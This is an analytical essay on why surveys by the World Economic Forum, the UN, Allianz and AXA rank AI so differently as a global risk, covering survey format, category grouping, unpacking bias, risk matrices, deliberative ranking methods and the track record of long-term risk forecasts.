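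The UN's definition is much closer to the Forum's. Both cover intended and unintended harms, and both mention generative AI. But the UN's covers harm to "societies and ecosystems", while the Forum's also lists individuals, businesses and economies. The UN gives inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples, while the Forum gives none. Three of these examples overlap with separate entries on the UN's list for inequality, large-scale war and misinformation. The Forum has the same double-counting problem, but the overlap is more explicit in the UN's definition.

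The UN also combines AI with other frontier technologies, which probably lowers AI's rank. The World Economic Forum lists them separately. In its autumn 2023 survey, the closest in time to the first UN survey, AI ranked 6th over ten years and frontier technologies 24th. The UN's combined category ranked 17th, roughly where one would expect it if some respondents were thinking of language models and others of quantum computers. Combining them can't explain the whole gap between 17th and 6th, because the UN survey also had a longer horizon and different respondents, but it means the gap doesn't necessarily reflect different opinions about AI.

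AXA's item also covers big data, so respondents may count worries about privacy and the misuse of personal information that have little to do with recent AI systems. Allianz lists misinformation as an example of AI risk and has no separate item for it. A respondent worried mainly about misinformation would therefore raise AI's position in Allianz's survey but might leave it unchanged in the Forum's, where misinformation is a separate risk.

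### Three choices or 33 scores

AI ranked 2nd in the Allianz survey for the year ahead and 30th in the Forum's survey for the next two years, the most striking gap in the table. The surveys took place within three months of each other.

As with AI's 8th and 30th places within the Forum's own survey, part of the gap comes from the difference between votes and averages. Suppose 32% of people consider AI a top threat and would score it 7, while the other 68% are barely worried and would score it 2. The average is

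0.32 × 7 + 0.68 × 2 = 3.6,

which is close to the Forum's actual two-year score of 3.50 for AI. Now take a risk that everyone scores 5 but that nobody puts among their three biggest worries. It beats AI easily on the average and gets no votes at all in a survey like Allianz's. Tallies of top choices therefore favour topical risks, while averages favour risks that hardly anyone dismisses.

The Forum's vote on the current year, in which AI received 4%, helps to show how much of the gap this explains. In Allianz's survey, the shares for all risks add up to 274%, so people made about 2.7 choices each, and AI's part of all the choices was

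32 / 274 ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

AI's share in the Allianz survey is three times its share in the Forum's vote. Allianz lists 20 risks instead of 33, so each should collect more votes, but only about 1.7 times as many. The rest of the difference is probably because the two surveys ask different questions. Many people expect AI to cause trouble at work without expecting it to cause a global crisis next year.

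The format matters less over ten years, because so many of the Forum's respondents gave AI a high score that it would rank high under either method. That may be one reason AXA's experts, who also looked five to ten years ahead, ranked it close to the Forum's 5th place.

### How much has concern risen?

Allianz calls AI's climb from 10th to 2nd the biggest jump of the year. The share of respondents who chose it rose from 10% to 32%. However, Allianz also renamed the category. In the previous survey it was "New technologies", with the risk impact of artificial intelligence only as an example in brackets, so someone worried about AI could easily have missed it when skimming the list.

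The new name can't be the only cause, since a lot happened in AI that year, but nobody can say how much it contributed without a comparison group that saw the old wording. The change also affects the ranking history on Allianz's website, where AI's ranks from 2021 to 2025, between 10th and 14th, are for the old category.

AXA's survey offers better evidence of a real increase in concern about AI. It used the name "AI and big data" in both years, and AI rose from 4th to 1st among experts and from 7th to 2nd among the public, according to Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026). AXA added social fragmentation to its list of risks, but a new option is unlikely to have raised AI's rank. Among the experts who ranked AI highly, 54% thought the risk was emerging rapidly and only 9% (3% in Europe) thought public authorities were well prepared for it.

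AXA published these results in October 2026, more than a year after the Forum's respondents answered. AI's 5th place in the Forum's ranking may therefore understate how worried the same people would be now.

A surprising national rank for AI in either the Forum's or Allianz's survey is weak evidence of a national difference. In the Forum's survey of executives, Germans chose AI more often than any other risk, but it missed the top five in the United Kingdom and India. In Allianz's survey, AI came second in the United Kingdom and India but missed the top three in Germany. The Forum's respondents were thinking of their country and Allianz's of an industry, which might explain some of the disagreement. Small samples might explain more. Allianz had an average of 34 respondents per country and publishes results for any country with at least 15. With 34 respondents, a share of 32% has a margin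 of error of about 16 percentage points, though the larger countries presumably had more respondents.

### Do the insurers have a reason to exaggerate?

Allianz and AXA both sell insurance against the kinds of risk their surveys cover, and both surveyed their own staff or professional contacts. AXA also reports that 68% of the public see a key role for insurance in dealing with emerging risks. Worried people are more likely to buy insurance, so the companies may be presenting their results in the most alarming light.

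Although AI is the second-ranked risk of the year, Allianz's *AI Risk*, an article on insurance claims, reports that the number of clearly confirmed AI-related losses remains limited. Judged by current claims alone, AI would not be among the most significant causes of loss.

Allianz gives two reasons for concern about AI, even though the risk hasn't yet cost much. Losses tend to follow some time after companies adopt a technology, and in many cases AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it. A convincing phishing email, for example, looks much the same whether a person or a language model wrote it. Michael Daum, who leads the company's work on AI claims, says that AI often appears "not as the direct cause, but as an aggravating factor". Both reasons are plausible, but an insurer that wanted to sell cover for AI risks would also have a commercial interest in giving them, and the claims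 data can't settle whether they are right. If losses do follow adoption, payouts should rise noticeably within a few years.

The claims data cover only companies' insured losses, so they include almost nothing about the harms that put AI near the top of the Forum's ten-year list, such as graduates being unable to find a first job.

### When scientists rated the Forum's list

The best direct test of whether a different panel would have ranked AI differently is from 2021, when Sustainability in the Digital Age and its partners asked scientists to rate the Forum's 35 risks for that year, using the same descriptions, scales and ten-year horizon. The scientists gave higher ratings than the Forum's respondents but ranked the risks in a fairly similar order. They rated every risk higher on both scales except debt crises and prolonged economic stagnation.

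The scientists may have been more worried, but other factors could also explain their higher scores. They answered in June and July 2021, at least five months after the Forum's respondents and further into the pandemic. About a fifth of those invited through the two main partner organisations took part, so self-selection may also have raised the scores. Scientists might also use the upper end of a scale more freely. If a panel scores every risk 0.3 points higher, its ranking stays the same, so ranks are safer than scores for comparing panels.

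The difference was particularly large for some environmental risks, such as geophysical disasters and natural resource crises, which fits the scientists' expertise. People seem to give higher ratings to the dangers they study, so a panel with many AI specialists would probably rate AI higher.

The scientists' survey can't show by how much, because its list of risks had no separate item for AI. But the scientists' opinions about technology were already changing. In the first round, in 2019, none of the ten risks they rated most likely was technological. Two years later, digital inequality ranked 7th and digital power concentration 8th.

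The more recent UN and AXA results also suggest that the choice of panel affects AI's rank somewhat but not hugely. Business accounted for about 10% of the UN's respondents, compared with 38% of the Forum's, and Sub-Saharan Africa for 20%, compared with 6%. With panels this different, a gap of a dozen places could easily come from the panel, the merged category or both. AXA's comparison shows the panel's effect more clearly, because its experts and the public ranked the same list by the same standard. They placed AI one place apart in 2026 and three places apart in 2025.

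### Why officials keep AI off the chart

To decide what to prepare for, the UK government plots risks by likelihood and impact in its *National Risk Register*. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", such as a particular kind of flood or attack, and estimate how likely it is to happen within two years (for malicious acts) or five years (for accidents and natural hazards). The method is designed for acute risks, which are distinct events that require an emergency response.

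In the 2023 edition, the government instead described AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually wears down the economy, society or national security. It noted that advances in AI could affect both acute and chronic risks, for example by increasing disinformation. In July 2025 it published a separate analysis of 26 chronic risks, which includes AI but doesn't place it on the register's chart.

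There is a practical argument for treating AI as an amplifier of other risks and not plotting it separately. Suppose officials believe that AI has raised the chance of a crippling cyberattack on hospitals within two years from 4% to 6%. The register has one likelihood band for 1–5% and another for 5–25%, so the cyberattack moves up a band. If the officials then added a separate point for AI, the same attack would appear on the chart twice. A long-term condition is also hard to plot because it doesn't happen on a particular date, so there is no event whose likelihood anyone could estimate.

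A 2022 US law required an assessment of catastrophic risks, and the research organisation RAND prepared one for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. RAND assessed AI as one of six hazards, alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid and severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. It described much of the danger from AI as an increase in the other risks, including nuclear war and pandemics. It also judged that AI could destabilise economies, infrastructure and governments, or leave people with little power over their own future.

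Geologists can estimate from old deposits how often supervolcanoes erupt, and astronomers can count asteroids. No comparable record exists for AI, so rating all three risks on one probability scale would have meant comparing measured frequencies with something close to a guess.

Treating AI as an amplifier works well for malware, fraud and weapons design, where an older risk is already on the chart, but badly for loss of control, where there is no older risk to amplify. The label "chronic" is also a poor fit for an accident that happens within hours. Officials could write specific scenarios for such cases, such as an AI agent shutting down a national payment system for three days, and place those on the chart. Each scenario would cover only a small part of what people fear from AI, but a ministry could plan for it.

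## Why are diffuse technological risks hard to rank against one another, and which methods help?

People who agree on every fact about a set of risks can still rank them differently. The order depends on how they group the risks, how they weigh deaths against money, and whether they care more about the average outcome or the worst one. Take three invented risks over the next ten years:

| Risk | Chance of happening | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
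|---|---|---|---|
| A: routine online fraud | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| B: collapse of a payment system | 5% | 150 | 7.5 |
| C: riots after a false rumour | 30% | 20 | 6 |

A ranks first by expected loss, and B ranks first by worst case. The ranking by expected loss also depends on how the list groups the risks, even though the risks themselves stay the same. If B and C are merged into one item, that item has an expected loss of 7.5 + 6 = 13.5 and overtakes A. If A is instead split into two equal kinds of fraud, each has an expected loss of 4.5 and both drop to the bottom.

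### Grouping the risks

Any practical ranking has to group hazards into a manageable number of categories. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) argue in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that this grouping requires value choices, which can have important effects on the ranking. An environmental agency could group its risks by pollutant, by the activity that releases the pollutant, or by the resulting disease, and each choice would produce a different list. Morgan and colleagues recommend trying several groupings and borrowing from each, and think the categories should match the organisations that will manage the risks.

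AI does badly on that last test. A labour ministry deals with unemployment, a defence ministry with weapons and an electoral authority with fake polling dates, so none of them can tell from a high rank for "AI" what to do. Cyber insecurity does better, because many governments have an agency for it. Even so, the World Economic Forum's survey of executives lists cyber insecurity and cyber warfare separately, while its GRPS lists only cyber insecurity, which the Forum called "cyber espionage and warfare" until the latest edition.

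Merging risks in the example adds their expected losses together, but merging them in the GRPS doesn't add their average severity scores. Respondents may even give a combined risk a lower score than its most worrying part, as the old frontier technologies item suggests.

### A list of parts seems likelier than the whole

Psychologists have found that judgements of probability can fail to add up in a similar way. To explain this, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. "Unpacking" a description by naming the possibilities it contains makes the same event seem more probable. In one experiment, people put the probability that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. Others gave separate estimates for cancer (18%), heart attack (22%) and other natural causes (33%), which add up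 to 73%.

Expertise doesn't prevent this. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a combined 69%. The average estimate for gastroenteritis, one of the original two diagnoses, was 31% with the shorter list and 16% with the longer one.

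In a second test, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a heart attack patient. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four averages should have added up to 100% but came to 164%. Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the effect partly to memory, since a list reminds people of things they had overlooked, and partly to attention, since people give more weight to whatever the question names.

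In the Forum's survey, this probably puts AI at a disadvantage against cyber insecurity. The definition of cyber insecurity lists ransomware, data theft, online fraud and espionage, while the AI definition gives no examples of harm. Misinformation falls in between, because its definition lists "false, imposter, manipulated and fabricated content", but these terms are close to synonyms and bring few examples to mind. The size of the effect is unknown. The Forum asks about severity, not probability, and a respondent who reads the news can think of plenty of AI examples unaided.

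Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. The Forum could do the same by adding examples to the AI definition for a random half of its respondents. This would cost almost nothing, and the other half's answers would still be comparable with earlier years.

The same effect is a reason to be careful with the Delphi study's percentages. Its specialists judged each AI risk separately, with a detailed description, much as the Tel Aviv physicians each judged one outcome. Nothing limited the total across risks. *Support Theory* reports that the bias is weaker when people judge frequencies. Asking in how many of 100 possible futures a risk would occur might therefore help, though it is far from obvious that people can picture a hundred futures for AI.

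### Deaths, money, rights and trust

Suppose a wave of cyberattacks would cause $50 billion in losses and 100 deaths, while a wave of false medical advice would cause $5 billion in losses and 2,000 deaths. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, the cyberattacks are worse, at $51 billion against $25 billion. If each counts as $30 million, the false advice is worse, at $65 billion against $53 billion. The order changes at about $24 million per death, and data on cyberattacks or medical advice cannot settle whether the right value is above or below that.

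People have some practice in putting a price on safety, but much less in pricing a fair trial or trust in elections, where misinformation does much of its damage. *Understanding Risk*, a book from the US National Academies, notes that descriptions of risk problems often leave out fairness, prevention and rights, and that these omissions have led to disputes. A ranking that counts only deaths and dollars still involves a choice of weights, because it gives everything else a weight of zero.

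Gardoni and Murphy (2013), in *A Scale of Risk*, propose ranking risks by their source as well as by probability and consequences, because responsibility matters morally. On this view, a company that knowingly releases an unsafe model creates a graver risk than an earthquake with the same death toll. The Forum's AI category combines intended and unintended harm, so respondents who agree with Gardoni and Murphy can't rate the two separately.

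A common severity scale weighs different kinds of harm against each other, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. The Delphi study's catastrophic level starts at one million deaths or $100 billion, which equates one death with $100,000, about a hundredth of the value US regulators typically use. Some harms don't fit a scale. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about harm to AI systems, but none of the ten kinds of harm on the scale covered it. They told participants to adapt the human rights column, and several replied that their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view of the risk. The researchers left this risk out of their main chart.

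### Two causes, one disaster

Suppose criminals use AI to write malware that shuts down a hospital, and the attack works only because the hospital hasn't updated its computers. The attack does 20 units of damage. There would have been no damage without AI, so AI is responsible for all 20 units. There would also have been none if the computers had been updated, so cyber insecurity is responsible for all 20 too. The two contributions add up to 40, twice the actual damage.

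Scores can also add up to less than the total harm. If human writers and a language model both spread a rumour, and either would have been enough to start a riot, removing only one of them would not have prevented it. Each would score zero for a riot that did happen. Scores for interacting causes therefore don't have to add up to the total harm, however carefully people assign them.

The Delphi study's categories also overlap, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The classification they used had placed each entry from the literature in the single most relevant category. This avoids duplicate entries in a database, but a participant could still consider the same attack under two categories.

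One solution is to score disasters instead of causes, so that the hospital shutdown counts once. AI then no longer appears as a separate item, as happened in the UK's main risk chart. Another solution is to estimate how much each risk raises the chance of every other. For the Forum's 33 risks, that means 33 × 32 = 1,056 estimates, not counting combinations of three. The Forum approximates this with less work by asking which risks trigger which others.

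### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) is the classic account of two qualities that make a hazardous technology seem worse to people than its expected damage would suggest. One is dread, the sense that it is uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. The other is unfamiliarity, when the hazard is new, hard to observe or poorly understood.

Loss of control over AI is unusually dreaded and unfamiliar. Ransomware is familiar, and few people dread misleading headlines. If these feelings affect the Forum's scores, AI should rank higher than its expected damage justifies, and cyber insecurity and misinformation lower. The results only partly fit this pattern. Misinformation ranks above AI over both two and ten years, and AI's two-year rank of 30th is lower than one would expect if respondents dreaded it. They may dread the AI of 2036 but not the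 AI of 2028, in which case their scores also depend on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

Dread can reflect reasonable values, such as objecting more to a danger imposed by others than to an equally deadly one a person chose, or wanting a margin of safety where scientists understand little. It becomes a problem when nobody can tell how much of a risk's score comes from these values and how much comes from a false belief about the number of victims.

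### What rating scales lose

Many organisations sort risks with a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of impact on the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%. They can also give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

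The blog Eight to Late (2009) goes through Cox's proof that a risk matrix can do worse than a random ranking when the more damaging risks tend to be the less probable ones.

In a simple example, probability and damage are each measured from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, so one falls as the other rises. A risk matrix divides each scale at 0.5. It rates a risk as low if both values are below 0.5, and as medium if one is above 0.5.

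| Probability | Damage | Expected harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | Medium |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.140 | Low |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

The "low" risk has four times the expected harm of either "medium" one. Every low risk on this line has an expected harm above 0.125 and every medium risk is below it, so the matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order, while random guessing would get about half of them right.

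AI harms probably follow this pattern, since fraud and faulty answers are common and fairly small, while the catastrophes people fear are improbable. A risk matrix is therefore a particularly poor tool for ranking AI harms, and it is most likely to misrank those of moderate likelihood and severity, such as a regional bank failure after a cyberattack.

The GRPS has no cells, so it avoids this error, but its severity scale still compresses differences in harm, as it did with the unlikely war in the military example. The same problem affects cyber insecurity and misinformation, since a respondent who thinks a cyberattack could do a thousand times as much harm as a false story cannot record that difference.

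### The EPA's comparative risk projects

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced these problems decades before anyone surveyed leaders about AI. In 1987 it concluded that officials too often considered environmental risks in isolation and responded to political perceptions instead of actual risk. Agencies at every level of US government then ran comparative risk projects, which put many environmental problems on one list.

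*Comparative risk and public policy* describes the procedure, using Vermont as an example. Participants first gathered the best available information on each problem's causes and consequences, then used their judgement to rank the problems by risk. They set priorities for action only in a second phase. This usefully separates how bad a problem is from what a government should do about it, and it makes people look at evidence before they vote.

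The projects did less to solve the problems of grouping and weights. In *Comparative Risk Projects*, Konisky tried to compare their rankings of risks to human health and found that differences in design complicated the comparison. Konisky writes elsewhere that the projects shared a general procedure, but that their differences were numerous and had a "profound impact" on the results. One state's list therefore couldn't simply confirm or contradict another's, and the same is true of the surveys that rank AI anywhere from 1st to 30th.

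RAND's 2024 assessment of six catastrophic hazards is the closest equivalent for AI. A fuller version would need a team to collect evidence on each AI harm and a panel to judge it, which might take a year for one country.

### Deliberative ranking, step by step

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University responded to the weaknesses of these projects with a more systematic procedure. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, point out that earlier rankings described risks in widely varying ways, used materials that made comparison difficult, and left their own validity untested. Their method has five steps:

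1. The organisers choose the risks and decide how to group them.
2. They choose the attributes that will describe every risk, such as deaths per year, the worst single event, and how well scientists understand the risk.
3. Specialists write a summary sheet of a few pages for each risk, with the same table of attributes at the top.
4. Participants study the sheets and rank the risks, first alone and then in a group. They also say how much each attribute matters to them, and the organisers calculate a second ranking from these weights. Anyone whose two rankings conflict can reconsider either.
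5. The organisers report the final order together with the disagreements behind it.

The specialists supply the facts and the participants supply the values, so one can tell whether a disagreement is about facts or values. Sheets with a uniform format also reduce the unpacking problem, because every risk gets the same amount of detail. Showing both the yearly average and the worst single event lets participants rank A and B from the opening example by deciding which figure matters more to them, instead of guessing.

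The team tested the method on 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary school. In a study with 218 risk managers, participants' direct rankings agreed reasonably well with rankings calculated from the weights they gave each attribute. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which attributes were important. This suggests that many risks are worse than others under almost any sensible weighting of attributes such as deaths and dollars. But agreement was lower for a set of risks with especially variable outcomes.

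The method has also worked outside schools. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a test in China in which five groups of eight or nine people ranked ten environmental hazards. In the United States, members of the public ranked ten homeland security hazards using sheets that listed 17 attributes. They ranked pandemic influenza first and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure last.

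Participants in the American sessions ranked cyberattacks last, while the Forum's respondents ranked cyber insecurity 6th over two years and 8th over ten. This suggests that people judge cyber risk differently when they see it beside a table of deaths and economic losses from hurricanes. It can't show that the Forum's respondents are wrong, because the American sessions took place more than a decade ago, used a small, unrepresentative sample, and covered only attacks on infrastructure.

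*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compared the method with a nationally representative survey on homeland security risks. The deliberative rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias. This comparison is probably the most relevant test for the GRPS, which people also fill in quickly and alone.

### What would it take to do this for AI?

The main drawback is the preparation required. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000), in *2000 Progress Report*, call the summary sheets "very labor intensive" because each needs a great deal of specific information and repeated review. The researchers went through more than 400 technical reports and publications for the ten homeland security hazards. Participants would also find a long list confusing. Earlier studies asked them to rank only 6 to 14 hazards for this reason, so the Forum's list of 33 risks would have to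 shrink by more than half.

The Delphi study comes closest to a trial of group risk ranking on AI, because its participants exchanged reasons between rounds. But they didn't have standard sheets estimating each risk's deaths and losses, and nobody had to rank all 24 risks by severity and defend the ranking to a group.

A sheet for AI-written fraud would be fairly easy to write, and one for misinformation somewhat harder. A sheet for loss of control would need a figure for average deaths per year, which might range from zero to millions. The homeland security participants disagreed most about terrorist nuclear detonations and toxic chemical accidents, which have large consequences and an uncertain likelihood. The method would probably produce a credible ranking of everyday AI harms but much less agreement about the risks that worry specialists most. Even then, the participants would at least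 know that they disagreed about a probability rather than the meaning of "AI".

*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the US Department of Homeland Security adapted the method to cross-border threats ranging from terrorism and drug smuggling to invasive species. The department sought consensus on which threats stood out from the rest. A short list of AI harms that clearly stand out would likewise be easier to defend than a ranking from 1 to 24.

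### Weighted scores and incident records

Multi-criteria scoring is a cheaper way to deal with harms of different kinds. An organisation scores each risk on several criteria, gives each criterion a weight, and adds up the results:

total score = *w₁s₁* + *w₂s₂* + *w₃s₃* + …

Here *s* is the score on one criterion, such as deaths or loss of trust, and *w* is its weight. The weights are explicit, so anyone who disagrees with them can change them and check whether the order changes. The formula doesn't determine the right weights, so the organisation still has to decide whose to use. It also has to avoid overlapping criteria, such as "economic loss" and "lost jobs", which would count much of the same harm twice.

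Two research teams have tried to rank AI harms without asking anyone for exact weights. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extends the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to cover the severity and frequency of several kinds of harm at once. It applies the extended index to records of AI incidents collected by MIT. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms had the highest values on this index.

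*AI Harmonics* (2025) needs even less information, only an order of severity from mildest to worst. In AIAAIC, a different collection of incidents, it found that political and economic harms were the most concentrated, while financial and business harms were spread more evenly.

Both methods measure how concentrated harm is, not how large it is. A kind of harm can have a high Gini index because one incident caused nearly all of its damage, even if the total was modest. Incident records also can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so they help little in ranking loss of control. *AI Harmonics* reports as a strength that its ranking hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the order of severity at random. This shows that the ranking is stable, but also that it can't depend very much on how bad the harms are.

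### Ranking actions instead of risks

A government deciding where to spend money needs to know how much harm it can prevent, and the size of a risk is a poor guide to that. Saeri and colleagues cite the international standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to devote effort to each risk in proportion to its expected harm. In the opening example, A would get 40% of the budget because its expected loss is 9 out of a total of 22.5.

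Now suppose the same sum of money could lower the chance of A from 90% to 85%, of B from 5% to 3%, or of C from 30% to 10%. The expected losses it would prevent are

A: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

B: 0.02 × 150 = 3

C: 0.20 × 20 = 4.

The best use of the money is C, then B, then A, the reverse of the ranking by expected loss. Fraud is still the biggest of the three problems, but this sum would do little to reduce it.

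This approach also reduces the problem of categories, because analysts can estimate what a software update would prevent without deciding whether an attack on a hospital belongs to AI or to cyber insecurity. But it requires much more knowledge about what each measure costs and how well it works, and for most AI safeguards such estimates are little better than guesses. It can also favour small, measurable improvements over research that might prove useful later.

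The Delphi study's panel estimated the risks with and without additional safeguards, and the difference is a rough measure of how much safeguards could reduce each risk. By that measure, they would reduce the risks from competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks by about the same amount, nine or ten percentage points each. Because the panel didn't estimate costs, these results can suggest further research but aren't enough to decide how to allocate spending.

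The Forum also let respondents who gave a risk a 6 or 7 over ten years say which of nine approaches, such as global treaties, national regulation or research, had the most potential to reduce it. Their answers show which kinds of action they favour, but not how much harm a treaty would prevent or whether the same effort would achieve more against misinformation.

Even a perfect ranking of actions can mislead officials if they fund actions from the top until the money runs out. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that this method fails when the benefits of different actions are uncertain and correlated. Suppose two measures against deepfakes both rely on hidden watermarks. They prevent 10 and 9 units of loss if the watermarks work, and none if they don't. A third measure trains bank staff to spot fraud and prevents 8 units if it works. The watermarks and the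 training each have a 50% chance of working, independently of each other. If officials can fund only two measures and follow the ranking, they choose both watermark measures and face a 50% chance of preventing no loss. Replacing the second measure with the training cuts that chance to 25%, while the average loss prevented falls only from 9.5 units to 9.

The expected savings are 5, 4.5 and 4, so the two watermark measures come first on a priority list. Together, they have a 50% chance of achieving nothing. One watermark measure plus the training has only a 25% chance of achieving nothing, and its expected saving is only slightly lower, at 9 instead of 9.5. A cautious government would prefer this second pair, but it has to compare combinations to find that out, because scores for single measures don't show the chance that both fail.

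### The case for a rough ranking

The better methods are slow compared with how quickly AI changes. If a team had started writing summary sheets on AI risks in 2024 and spent two years on them, much of the content would have been out of date on publication. A survey that takes respondents a few minutes can run every year, cover 33 subjects and reach people in dozens of countries. It can also record a new concern before anyone has the data to assess it properly.

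Repeating the survey makes some of its faults less serious. The Forum's definition of the AI risk has never included examples, so any bias this causes should be similar each year and largely cancel out in comparisons over time. It won't cancel out if the effect changes, for instance because respondents now think of more AI harms without prompting. Even so, keeping a survey with a known fault unchanged is often more useful for spotting trends than replacing it with a series of better surveys whose results can't be compared.

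A ranking can also be useful for the discussion it starts. Morgan and colleagues write that promoting dialogue was a main aim of many of the EPA's regional projects, so the lack of attention to method wasn't a serious problem. They add that regulators who want to base decisions on a ranking need procedures that researchers have justified and tested. The Forum's list mostly serves to promote discussion, by getting ministers, executives and journalists to talk about the same 33 risks every January. Whether AI ranks 5th or 7th hardly matters for that purpose.

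Readers may trust a rough ranking more than its method justifies. A risk that sounds abstract, or that the survey doesn't list separately, may never reach the agenda, and leaving it out every year will make it look unimportant. The easiest protection is to use the survey only to choose subjects for closer study. AI, misinformation and cyber insecurity all rank in the top ten over ten years, so all three would qualify. Researchers could then replace them with perhaps a dozen specific harms, each listed only once, and give participants a summary sheet on each.

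## How well do ten-year judgements of risk hold up, and how could this one be checked?

Nothing that happens by 2036 could prove AI's 5th-place ranking right or wrong, because the AI category has no resolution criterion (a rule set in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true). If ten million people lose their jobs to AI and it also helps to cure several cancers, some readers will say the 2026 report was right and others that it exaggerated, and the category's definition gives no way to decide between them.

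The World Economic Forum says in the preface that its report "does not offer predictions". The Forum says the report describes possible futures so that people can prevent or manage them. This aim makes the ranking even harder to check, because if governments take the 5th place seriously, regulate AI well and avoid the worst outcomes, the ranking will look like a false alarm even though it helped prevent the harm.

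Still, respondents scored the "likely impact" of AI over a fixed period, which is a judgement about the future however the preface describes it. The Forum's older rankings can be compared with later events, and the two-year score from the same survey can be compared with events since September 2025. Researchers have also tested how well people forecast ten or more years ahead.

### Infectious disease before and after COVID-19

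COVID-19 is the obvious test of the Forum's record, since nobody doubts that it harmed a significant share of the world's population and GDP.

*The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* (Knutson, 2020) reports that pandemics ranked in the top five for impact in 2007 and 2008. By 2013, respondents gave "vulnerability to pandemics" a below-average likelihood for the next ten years, according to a critical blog post, *The World Economic Forum's Mediocre Record at Predicting Global Risks* (2023). Infectious disease then jumped to 2nd for impact in 2015, just after the Ebola epidemic, and dropped out of the top five a year later.

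The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020) ranked infectious disease 10th for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. The report, published on 15 January 2020, eight days before the lockdown of Wuhan, didn't mention COVID-19. By October, the risk had climbed 28 places in one of the Forum's rankings, according to Giger (2020), the chief risk officer of Zurich Insurance Group. But the 2024 report ranked it 23rd over two years and 19th over ten, down from 6th two years earlier (Iannuzzi Zubler, 2024, *How misperceptions of risk could undermine global risk resilience*).

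The low likelihood rating in 2020 wasn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who gives a pandemic a 20% chance within ten years isn't wrong just because one happens. The swings in the rankings are harder to defend, because the true danger can't have risen and fallen with them. Iannuzzi Zubler, who also works for Zurich, notes that the data show a fairly flat risk of epidemics over time. Part of the fall after 2022 may come from the Forum's switch to severity scores, and new vaccines may have made the next pandemic less frightening, but neither explains the spike in 2015.

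The World Economic Forum's *The World Needs to Wake Up to Long-Term Risks* (2021) defends the Forum's record, describing a global pandemic as something its report had been "highlighting since 2006". That is fair to the written chapters, since the 2016 edition warned that Ebola would not be the last outbreak, but it is less convincing as a defence of the ranking. A list of 30 or more risks will include most disasters that later occur, so the useful information is in the order. In January 2020, pandemics were not among the top five risks by either likelihood or impact.

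### Do the rankings follow the news?

Børge Brende, then president of the World Economic Forum, wrote in the Forum's *COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* (2020) that people tend to fear whatever they have experienced or seen in the media, even when a survey asks them to think ten years ahead. Climate risks, for example, began to dominate the Forum's survey in 2016, the warmest year on record at the time.

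The two-year rankings still seem to follow this pattern. Extreme weather was the top two-year risk in the 2022 edition but has since fallen to 4th, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026). Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to 1st in the 2026 report, after a year of trade disputes. But it would be odd if respondents had ignored those disputes, since the latest news is often the best evidence available for a two-year outlook.

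Risks have sometimes ranked high before they materialised. The 2007 edition listed a "blow up in asset prices" among its top five risks for both likelihood and impact, before the worst of the financial crisis. Concern about asset bubbles then faded as the economy recovered.

People can also easily find a news story that fits a change in rank after the fact. Armed conflict rose from 24th to 7th on the ten-year list in 2010–2011, and the World Economic Forum suggests this was partly because of the Syrian civil war, which began in March 2011. But the Forum publishes its report in January and surveys people months earlier, so unless "2010–2011" refers to a later survey, respondents raised their scores before the war started.

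AI's ten-year rank could be following the news too. Unlike the rank of infectious disease after Ebola, it has stayed high. That could mean that respondents hold a settled view of AI, or only that AI has stayed in the news. The Forum describes technological risks as among the most volatile on its long-term list. The list has also changed a great deal. In 2006 its technological risks included nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields and "pervasive computing", none of which is a separate item today. By 2036 the Forum may well have split or renamed the AI category, which would leave no matching item to compare with today's.

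### A test that used the past

Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, compared the Forum's ratings with real events. They took the likelihood ratings of 50 risks from the 2013 report, on a scale from 1 to 5, and converted each average rating *L* into a probability for the next ten years:

probability = (*L* − 1) / 4.

A rating of 3 therefore meant a 50% chance. The researchers then searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide, for every month from 2000 to 2012, whether each risk had materialised. The ratings matched this history much better than a model that treated all 50 risks as equally likely. Szymanski and colleagues call them "excellent estimates" of ten-year probabilities.

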